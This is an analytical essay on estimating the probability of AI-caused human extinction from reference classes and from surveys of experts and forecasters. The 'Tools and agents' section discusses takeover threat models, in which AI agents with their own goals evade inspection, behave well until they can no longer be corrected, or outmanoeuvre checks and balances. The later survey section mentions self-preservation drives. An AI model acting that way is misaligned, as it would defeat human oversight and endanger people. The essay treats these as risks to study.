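These limits are much less reassuring than they may seem. Suppose every threatening invention had carried a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of surviving 81 of them, but a 48% chance of surviving seven. A 10% estimate for AI therefore conflicts with the list of 81 only if AI is no more dangerous than a typical entry on it, and doesn't conflict with the list of seven at all.

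Using an upper limit as the prior for the sake of caution would also be a mistake. If we shrink a 10% estimate toward 49% with a weight of 0.2, the median result is 38%, although nothing in the record suggests that the risk is that high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately high figure can backfire in later calculations.

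Another weakness of the count of zero is that it stays zero for much milder disasters. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines the devastation of civilisation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of global output for more than a decade. By his account, no invention has yet done this to humanity as a whole. With nine categories, the Jeffreys prior therefore gives a 5% chance that the next one devastates civilisation and the same chance that it kills everyone. Both figures can be right only if every invention that devastates civilisation also kills everyone. If one in ten did, the chance of extinction would be 0.5%.

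### Which inventions count

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and nobody has drawn a black one so far.

Using the urn as a reference class requires deciding which grey balls once looked black, and the answer changes with hindsight. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this, but added that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work. For that reason alone, an observer in 1945 could reasonably have counted the bomb as a possible black ball.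 We now know that the atmosphere was never going to ignite, so surviving the test is not evidence of either luck or good management.

Whoever makes the list can also lower the probability by making it longer. If someone adds 20 inventions that gave little reason for fear, the Jeffreys figure for the long list falls from 0.61% to 0.49%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Freitas-Groff's rule was to include inventions for which he could construct a story of catastrophe. That admits a great many inventions, and the stories for some are surely much weaker than the arguments about AI. A fairer list would contain only inventions that well-informed people at the time seriously feared might end humanity. That list would probably be short, so the estimate would depend mostly on the starting distribution.

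Counting by category seems better than counting by invention, because similar inventions don't provide independent evidence. If humanity could survive one type of bomb, it could probably survive a slightly different one. But categories can be drawn broadly or narrowly, and the two priors that start at 50% apply that figure to whatever unit the list uses. Davidson noticed a similar problem with units of time. Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of human-level AI within the first ten years of research if each trial is a year, but 99% if each trial is a month.

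Counting by year or by amount of activity avoids lists altogether, though the results vary even more. *a toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to the urn. If n draws have produced no black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws is

m/(n + m + 1)

The post presents results for four definitions of a draw, though its author is openly unsure about the model. The last column of the table gives the results with the Jeffreys prior.

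| One draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |
| A year in the past 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% | 15% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% | 38% |
| $1 billion of economic output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% | 69% |

These probabilities cover extinction from all new technologies together over a century, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for a single invention. The model uses no facts about any dangerous technology, and when the numbers of past and future draws are both large, the probability depends only on their ratio. The model gives 90% for economic output because it assumes that output over the next century will be nearly ten times the total since 1750.

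The post concludes only that a harmless past can't make us very confident about a future with far more technological change, which seems right. A commenter objects that Laplace's rule is too pessimistic because it implies that a black ball will turn up eventually. The commenter would give some chance to the urn containing none.

The same commenter also raises survivorship bias, which is harder to deal with here than for natural hazards. Advanced AI requires electricity, modern physics and many of the other inventions that might be on the list, so anyone worrying about AI has already survived most of the list, however dangerous it was. This resembles the earlier case in which science always takes a fixed time to develop and only the years since then count as evidence.

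### Recalls, drug withdrawals and AI accidents

Some harms from technology are common enough to count. Freitas-Groff collected American data on defective products:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Car models recalled within 50 years of production | 58.5% |
| Car models recalled for a defect that could kill | 8.2% |
| New drugs with a safety problem after approval | 32% |
| New drugs withdrawn for safety reasons | 1.35% |
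| Meat recalled, by weight | 0.02% |

He also estimated the much smaller chance that a defect kills the product's owner. For a car owner it is about 1 in 27 million, which relies on his guess that a dangerous recalled part kills one owner in a million. Across the whole class, his estimates run from 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%. Their weighted mean is 2.3%, but it has little significance because the estimates differ by a factor of nearly three billion.

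An AI catastrophe would require a system to have a serious defect and that defect to lead to extinction. Recall data might help us estimate how often complex products have serious defects, but they contain no information about whether such a defect in an AI would lead to extinction. Freitas-Groff gives the recall rates some weight because, on some views, any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic. But those views rest on arguments about AI, so the recall rates help only with estimating the chance of a defect.

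Recall rates also depend on how much people care about safety. The share of cars with reported defects rose over several decades, which Freitas-Groff attributes to greater concern about safety, not to worse cars. A high recall rate can mean that regulators are finding problems and manufacturers are fixing them. For AI, the worrying case would be a defect that nobody found or that nobody could fix.

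Accidents involving existing AI systems seem more relevant. Freitas-Groff used a public database of AI incidents and found that 11% of major AI companies had a "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious national or global disruption. He then fitted several curves to the harm from each incident and extended them to eight billion deaths. Normal curves put the chance of that many deaths at essentially zero. Pareto curves, which have heavy tails, put it between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600 a year. The highest figure came from data that counted people repressed as well as people killed.

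None of his curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he warns readers to treat all of these extrapolations with great skepticism. At most a few dozen incidents in the data had killed anyone. The estimated chance that AI kills everyone in a given year is higher than the chance that the products of any AI company ever do, or even those of all AI companies since 1982 combined, which is impossible if taken literally. He calls this result a fluke of the fitting.

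More data would help only a little. The OECD has recorded more than 14,000 AI incidents, according to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*. A larger sample would show more precisely how often AI systems cause small and medium-sized harms, but extinction would still be far more severe than anything in the data. Estimates of its probability would therefore depend on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate, as they did for wars and famines. Rowe and Beard (2018) make the same point about existential risks in general in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. Because humans have never gone extinct, researchers can't observe how milder events relate to extinction and have to use some subjective judgement.

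AI accidents and AI extinction also may not belong on the same curve, because they would probably have different causes. Most accidents happen because a system fails at its task, such as recognising a pedestrian. People who fear extinction mainly worry about systems that are very good at achieving the wrong goal. Better engineering could make accidents rarer while systems became more capable of deliberate harm.

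### Tools and agents

Freitas-Groff says that superhuman AI fits more obviously among past technologies than in any of his other reference classes. People invent it, companies sell it and governments can regulate it. Societies have learned to live with dangerous inventions before. After scientists found that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out. More than 70 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, only nine countries had nuclear weapons and no one had used one in war again. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and efforts to stop the weapons from spreading.

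But he thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly through luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. For physical reasons that no regulator controlled, it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, no government could have kept the bomb from people willing to use it.

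Near misses are better evidence of how well people manage dangerous technologies than the absence of catastrophes is. One study of nuclear near misses that Bostrom cites put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would avoid nuclear war below 50%, though some prominent scholars of international security think such a war was always very unlikely. If the study is right, the two countries were lucky, and their record overstates how well people manage such technologies. Even so, a nuclear war would not necessarily have caused extinction.

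The main objection to using past technologies as a reference class is that they had no goals of their own, so they did not try to evade inspection or resist a ban. People usually adapt to a dangerous tool by changing it or the rules after they notice it causing harm. An AI system with its own goals might behave well until people could no longer correct it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, locates much of the danger in an agent that gains such a decisive advantage in thinking and strategy that formal checks and balances may not work against it.

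Bostrom finds no human civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, with possible exceptions among small societies, such as the people of Easter Island, who may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. He does find civilisations destroyed by other people's inventions. European ships and weapons could count as such inventions for many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Technology was deadliest to a civilisation when it belonged to outsiders whose goals conflicted with its own. If advanced AI acts on its own goals, humans could be in the same position as those indigenous peoples.

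However, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even an AI with goals different from ours would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans, and would more probably cooperate with us or avoid us. The argument concerns agents that have power over each other, so it is most convincing while AI still needs people to run power stations and repair machines. It would be weaker if AI could later do these things itself.

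The objection also applies more strongly to some AI systems than to others. A system that answers questions and stops is close to a tool, while one that pursues a project for weeks with little supervision is more like an employee. We can't learn from a list of old inventions how far developers will go in building the second kind, or whether they will still be able to correct it. Someone who accepts the objection should give the technology prior a wide spread, with a heavy tail toward higher risks. If the estimate they are shrinking toward that prior already relies on AI being an agent, they should not also raise the prior's centre for that reason, since this would count the same fact twice.

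Humanity's survival under powerful institutions is weak evidence that it would survive a powerful AI. A defender of the reference class might count institutions as past inventions that pursued goals, since Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutions and ideologies. States, armies and companies can follow aims that few of their members share, and they have killed enormous numbers of people without causing extinction. But they consist of people, who need food and breathable air and can refuse orders. An AI system might not depend on food, air or people's obedience.

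## What experts and forecasters say in surveys

Using a base rate for species or inventions requires judging how closely advanced AI resembles the past cases. In surveys, people who know the technology or have forecast well before make that judgement. Recent median estimates range from 0.38% among superforecasters to 25% among leaders in AI safety, and individual superforecasters differ from each other by far more than these medians do. Their disagreement matters because a prior needs a spread as well as a centre.

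### AI researchers in 2023

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The questions named different causes:

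| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | SD | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the general question (top row), the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

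The loss-of-control question should not get higher answers than the general one, because any catastrophe that results from people failing to control advanced AI also results from AI advances, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error. Perhaps naming a way for things to go wrong made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The effect is modest, at 0.75 in log-odds. Adding a limit of 100 years had even less effect, which suggests that most respondents either thought any catastrophe would happen within a century or paid little attention to the limit.

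Nearly everyone also answered a question that asked them to assume machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that such machines arrive and including other terrible outcomes should both raise the answers, so the lower mean may come from the format. People may be reluctant to put most of the 100% on one of five options.

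The medians have hardly changed over time. The general question also had a median of 5% in 2022, from 149 answers. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In a separate survey from 2019, mentioned in the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 524 researchers gave such outcomes a median of 2%.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, ran it again in 2024, but the results appear not to have been published yet. In October 2025 she described them as "coming soon" (Grace 2025, *FAQ*), and the AI Impacts blog lists no report of them. The newest published answers from this series are therefore three years old.

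### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The 0.38% prior in the earlier worked examples comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran from June to October 2022. The participants included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and 15 people who study existential risk in general. They gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. For AI causing human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the results were:

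| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in each small group's median, and individual answers varied far more widely. The highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and two were far lower.

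The groups disagreed more about the near future. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a gap of 5.3 in log-odds. For extinction by 2100, the gap was 2.1. A prior based on the tournament therefore depends more on which group it uses when the period is short.

Participants could earn money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about risks other than AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert across all the fields gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was about six times the superforecasters' for extinction from any cause and about eight times for extinction from AI. So part of the gap over AI may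 come from a general difference in how the two groups judge extreme risks.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

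| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists both thought rapid progress would be more dangerous because it would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

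Under rapid progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

These figures are conditional, so combining them into a single prior requires deciding how likely each scenario is. Treating the two as equally likely and ignoring everything in between gives about 6% by 2100. The 2022 tournament asked about an AI-caused catastrophe of this size by 2100 without any condition on the speed of progress. Experts gave a median of 12%, and superforecasters gave about 2%.

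Superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about some kinds of AI disaster. In the 2026 wave, their median chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. If superforecasters still think extinction is as unlikely as they did in 2022, they disagree with experts mainly about how far a disaster would spread rather than whether AI will cause one.

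### How the choice of respondents moves the median

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

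Everyone in this group gave at least 5%, the median among AI researchers. This is unsurprising, because people rarely make a career of preventing something they consider very unlikely. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably overrepresented worried people. Some respondents also stressed the difference between disempowerment and extinction. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

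People surveyed at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were even more worried than the leaders. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. The question closely followed AI Impacts' general question, and the median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%.

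The table compares this audience with other groups, including the two that the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately picked for their opposing views in 2023.

| Group | Median | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the 2023 collaboration | 0.12% | −6.7 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | −2.9 |
| Worried specialists in the 2023 collaboration | 20% | −1.4 |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | −1.1 |
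| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | about 50% | 0 |

Selection probably explains much of the gap between the Harvard audience and the researchers, but there are other reasons. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers. They also offered seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%, so answers of one in a million and 4% fell in the same range. AI also progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

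After the talk, the median rose to between 60% and 80%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them. So answers also depend on what respondents have just heard, at least among newcomers, though people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

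Grace doesn't think the same sort of selection explains the 5% median among AI researchers. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

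Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little". Their median was also 5%, and worry about AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, so it is hard to believe that activists produced the result.

The 85% who didn't reply may think differently in some other way, but the known differences are small. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to reply and had a median of 10%, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall figure. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. But senior researchers were about as worried as the rest. The share who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome was 58% overall, 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations, and 48% among those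 with 20 or more years in their field.

### When the public answers "1 in X"

Karger and colleagues also surveyed 912 college graduates outside the tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to estimate the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

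Estimates of extinction from any cause drop by 13.6 in log-odds, nearly twice the width of Freitas-Groff's range of priors. A format that can change answers this much could matter more than any other choice in this subject.

It isn't clear which answers are better. People rarely use percentages for very unlikely events, so someone who means "hardly any chance" may write 1% or 2% without thinking about how large that is. But the examples could mislead people too, because those who had just read about lightning and presidents may have looked for a number that sounded suitably rare. The median rate from the Jeffreys prior implies about a 1 in 11,000 chance of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards alone. It is hard to see how the chance from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, could be more than a thousand times smaller.

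The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same ten examples as percentages, or by asking for odds after showing examples of common events.

Grace disputes the suggestion that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something tiny. She argues that a person who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would also be hard to explain why many people wrote 10% or 50%. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. If it were common, people who had thought a lot about AI should have come across other rare events and lowered their figures, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

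These arguments do protect the median. However, Grace also says she wouldn't be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the median or the mean, but it matters a lot for a prior in log-odds, where 1% and one in a billion are 16 units apart.

Researchers are probably less easily swayed by a question's format than the public, because they are used to working with numbers and many have already formed a view, but the format still affects their answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task. This group's answers implied 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. As far as I know, nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers, and a survey that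 did would be valuable.

### Turning the answers into a prior

The general question to AI researchers is a good one to convert because it has the most answers. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of those answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5% and people favour round numbers, the quartiles must have been about 1% and 20%.

In log-odds, the quartiles are −4.60 and −1.39, which are 3.21 apart. The middle half of a bell curve covers 1.35 SDs, so the SD is

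3.21 / 1.35 ≈ 2.4

The median of 5% gives a centre of −2.94 in log-odds. This is almost exactly halfway between the quartiles, as it should be if a bell curve is a suitable shape.

The curve fits surprisingly well for one based on only three numbers. It implies a mean of 16.0% and an SD of 23%, and the actual answers had a mean of 16.2% and an SD of 23%. Its 95th percentile is 72%, close to the actual 70%. The curve fits less well near the middle, where answers bunch at round numbers. It implies that 38% of people would answer 10% or more, but 47% did.

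With the same noise SD of 2, the 10% estimate from the earlier examples gets a weight of 5.7/(5.7 + 4), or about 0.59. After shrinkage, the median is 7.5% and the mean is 14%.

This calculation treats each researcher's answer as a candidate for the ideal figure, the one a careful person would reach with unlimited thought. Another approach treats each answer as a noisy measurement of a single ideal figure. If the errors were independent, averaging 1,321 answers would shrink the SD from 2.4 to about 0.07. Arguments would then barely change the estimate, which is absurd given that the researchers disagree so much and have read many of the same things. If any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the SD is about 1.7.

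The choice of SD makes little difference to the 10% estimate, because 10% is already near the centre. The result is 5.0% with the smallest SD and 7.5% with the largest. The choice matters much more for a skeptic whose own arguments led to 0.01%. The skeptic ends up at 0.13% with an SD of 2.4, but at 5% with an SD of 0.07. The median of a survey is therefore not enough to define a prior, even for people who agree that it is the right centre.

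### Answers of exactly zero

An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity. If we set the centre of a prior by averaging the log-odds of the answers, a single zero makes the average minus infinity, and the prior gives catastrophe a probability of zero. No evidence could change this, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, and odds of zero stay at zero.

This happens in practice. In the 2022 tournament, seven of the 163 superforecasters and experts who gave a probability for AI extinction by 2100 answered exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Some may have thought extinction impossible, while others were probably rounding. An analyst who wants to average the log-odds has to leave these answers out or replace them with a small number, and any replacement is a guess:

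| Treatment of the seven zeros | Average log-odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | −5.4 | 0.45% |
| Replaced with 1 in a million | −5.8 | 0.31% |
| Replaced with 1 in a trillion | −6.4 | 0.17% |
| Replaced with 1 in a quadrillion | −6.7 | 0.13% |
| Kept at zero | −∞ | 0% |

Replacing the zeros also changes the spread. The range of the other answers suggests an SD of about 4, but replacing the seven zeros with one in a quadrillion raises it to about 7. A wider prior gives more weight to any new estimate, so including people who thought extinction essentially impossible can make it look more likely. With a noise SD of 2, a 10% estimate shrinks to 5.5% if we leave the zeros out, but only to 7.4% if we replace them.

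Medians and quartiles avoid most of this problem because zeros or tiny fractions in the bottom quarter of the answers don't affect them. The prior from the AI researchers' survey uses them for this reason. But its lower tail then depends on assuming a bell curve, and the tournament answers suggest that the real tail can be much longer. Without the zeros, the median tournament answer was about 1%. One in twenty answers was above 37%, about 4 units above the median in log-odds, and one in twenty was below one in a million, about 9 units below the median.

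It is more honest to keep the zeros separate. They make up seven of the 163 answers, or about 4%, so the prior can give a 4% chance that extinction from AI is practically impossible and spread the other 96% over a curve fitted to the remaining answers. This lowers the prior's mean by only 4% of its value, and nobody has to decide whether a zero stands for one in a million or one in a quadrillion.

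## Whether survey answers can serve as a prior

AI researchers surveyed about catastrophe have probably heard some of the arguments for worrying about it, and their answers reflect what they made of those arguments. Anyone who uses the survey as a prior and adjusts an argument-based estimate toward it may therefore count the same arguments twice.

### Counting one argument twice

Suppose a person who has heard no arguments about AI centres their prior on 1%, with an SD of 2 in log-odds. They then read a book whose argument leads to an estimate of 10%, with a noise SD of 2. Because the two SDs are equal, the shrinkage formula weights the prior and the estimate equally, and the median result is 3.2%.

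Now suppose that every researcher in a survey started from the same 1%, read the same book and did this calculation correctly. They all answer 3.2%. A newcomer reads the book too, takes the 10% from it and, hoping to be careful, shrinks it toward the survey. The newcomer ends up at 4.8%, although they know nothing that the researchers didn't know. If other people then treat the newcomer's answer as a prior for the same book, the error grows:

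| Times people count the book | Median | SD in log-odds | Middle two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.41 | 0.8% to 12% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 1.15 | 1.6% to 14% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 1.00 | 2.2% to 14% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 0.60 | 4.7% to 14% |

Counting the same evidence repeatedly moves the median gradually toward the book's figure, but the false confidence it creates is worse. If the evidence is counted once, as it should be, there is still a fair chance that the risk is below 1%. Counting it ten times almost eliminates that chance, even though nobody has found any new evidence against it.

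Double counting can also lower an estimate. If the book had argued for 0.01%, each extra count would have lowered the median. Survey respondents have also heard reassuring arguments, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone, and a skeptic who moves an estimate toward their answers can count those arguments twice.

### When one judge should move toward a group

Ten radiologists look at the same X-ray. One puts the chance of a tumour at 60%, and the other nine put it at about 20%. The first radiologist should move most of the way toward the others, even though all ten used the same evidence. Each may have misread the X-ray in a different way, and averaging their answers cancels some of those mistakes.

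The newcomer's calculation went wrong because the newcomer and the researchers all took their 10% from the same book. If the book was wrong, they were all wrong by the same amount, but the formula treated their errors as independent. Judges can use the same evidence without causing this problem, as long as their errors in interpreting it are independent.

In practice, errors are partly shared. We can split each person's error into a part common to everyone, with variance C, and a private part with variance E. The error in the average of N answers then has a variance of

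C + E/N

More respondents reduce the second term but not the first. If each person's error has an SD of 2 and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, C and E are both 2. The error SD of the survey average then stays above 1.4, however many people answer.

An ordinary reader who has followed the same debate as the researchers might arrive at 10%, then learn that 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5%. If the reader is neither better nor worse informed than the researchers, 10% is one more answer and deserves about 1/1,322 of the weight, so the reader should move to 5% and keep an SD of 1.4. Putting the same numbers into the shrinkage formula as though the errors were independent gives 6.3% with an SD of 1.15, which is too high and too confident. The 7.5% calculated earlier from the researchers' answers also assumed independent errors, so it suits someone with an unusual line of evidence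 better than someone who has read what everyone else has read.

A survey can serve as a prior for evidence that arrived after it. AI Impacts collected its answers in late 2023, so a person could start at 5% and update only on what AI systems built since then have done. They would have to leave out every argument already in circulation, which is difficult because people use those arguments to interpret the new evidence.

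### How well respondents know the arguments

The objection assumes that respondents know the case for AI risk, but many don't know it well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments for AI catastrophe. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only its name, and just 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

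Some respondents may have known the idea of instrumental convergence by another description. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is much of what the idea predicts.

People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Roughly a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study, and they alone could have produced much of the correlation. A strong effect is also hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, in which people who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

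Field then gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had about the same effect as the magazine article. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of how much an argument can change opinions, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

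If a respondent has never encountered an argument, shrinking toward their answer and then updating on the argument doesn't count it twice. But such an answer is based on little more than general impressions of technology, so other people have less reason to defer to it. A survey median combines answers from people who have studied the arguments with answers from people who haven't, and an analyst can't remove the arguments' influence using the published figures.

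### The accuracy of the 2022 forecasts

If some respondents interpret the evidence better than others, their answers should get more weight. The 2022 tournament offered a way to find them, because its questions covered the near future as well as the year 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

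Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 SDs apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 SDs below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one SD, which is good evidence that their errors were at least partly independent.

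The rule that predicts no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This makes it hard to learn about extinction from a forecasting record, because a person who always predicts no catastrophe has a perfect record until the first one happens.

On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four outcomes that occurred:

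| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on how fast language models improved. It is more realistic to treat them as a single question, with a ratio between two and four.

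Another possible explanation for the experts' advantage on AI is that they tend to expect faster technological progress than superforecasters do, and AI happened to progress fast. In two other fields where the experts expected faster progress, their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

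The most important result for choosing a prior is that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks up to 2100. So far, then, the tournament gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. A correlation could still appear when the next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### Underestimating progress and underestimating danger

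Most later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd also cites AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, so at least some of its results are now public. The median researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems.

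Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do, but danger also depends on what AI systems try to do and how people respond, so superforecasters did not necessarily underestimate it by a similar margin. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now, though the systems turned out much better than they had predicted. People can badly misjudge a technology's abilities and still judge its effects on the world fairly well, at least for a few years.

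The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also expected advanced AI to arrive eventually. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If someone with that view thinks a catastrophe would require such AI and puts the risk at 0.12%, becoming certain that the AI would arrive would raise their estimate only to 0.13%.

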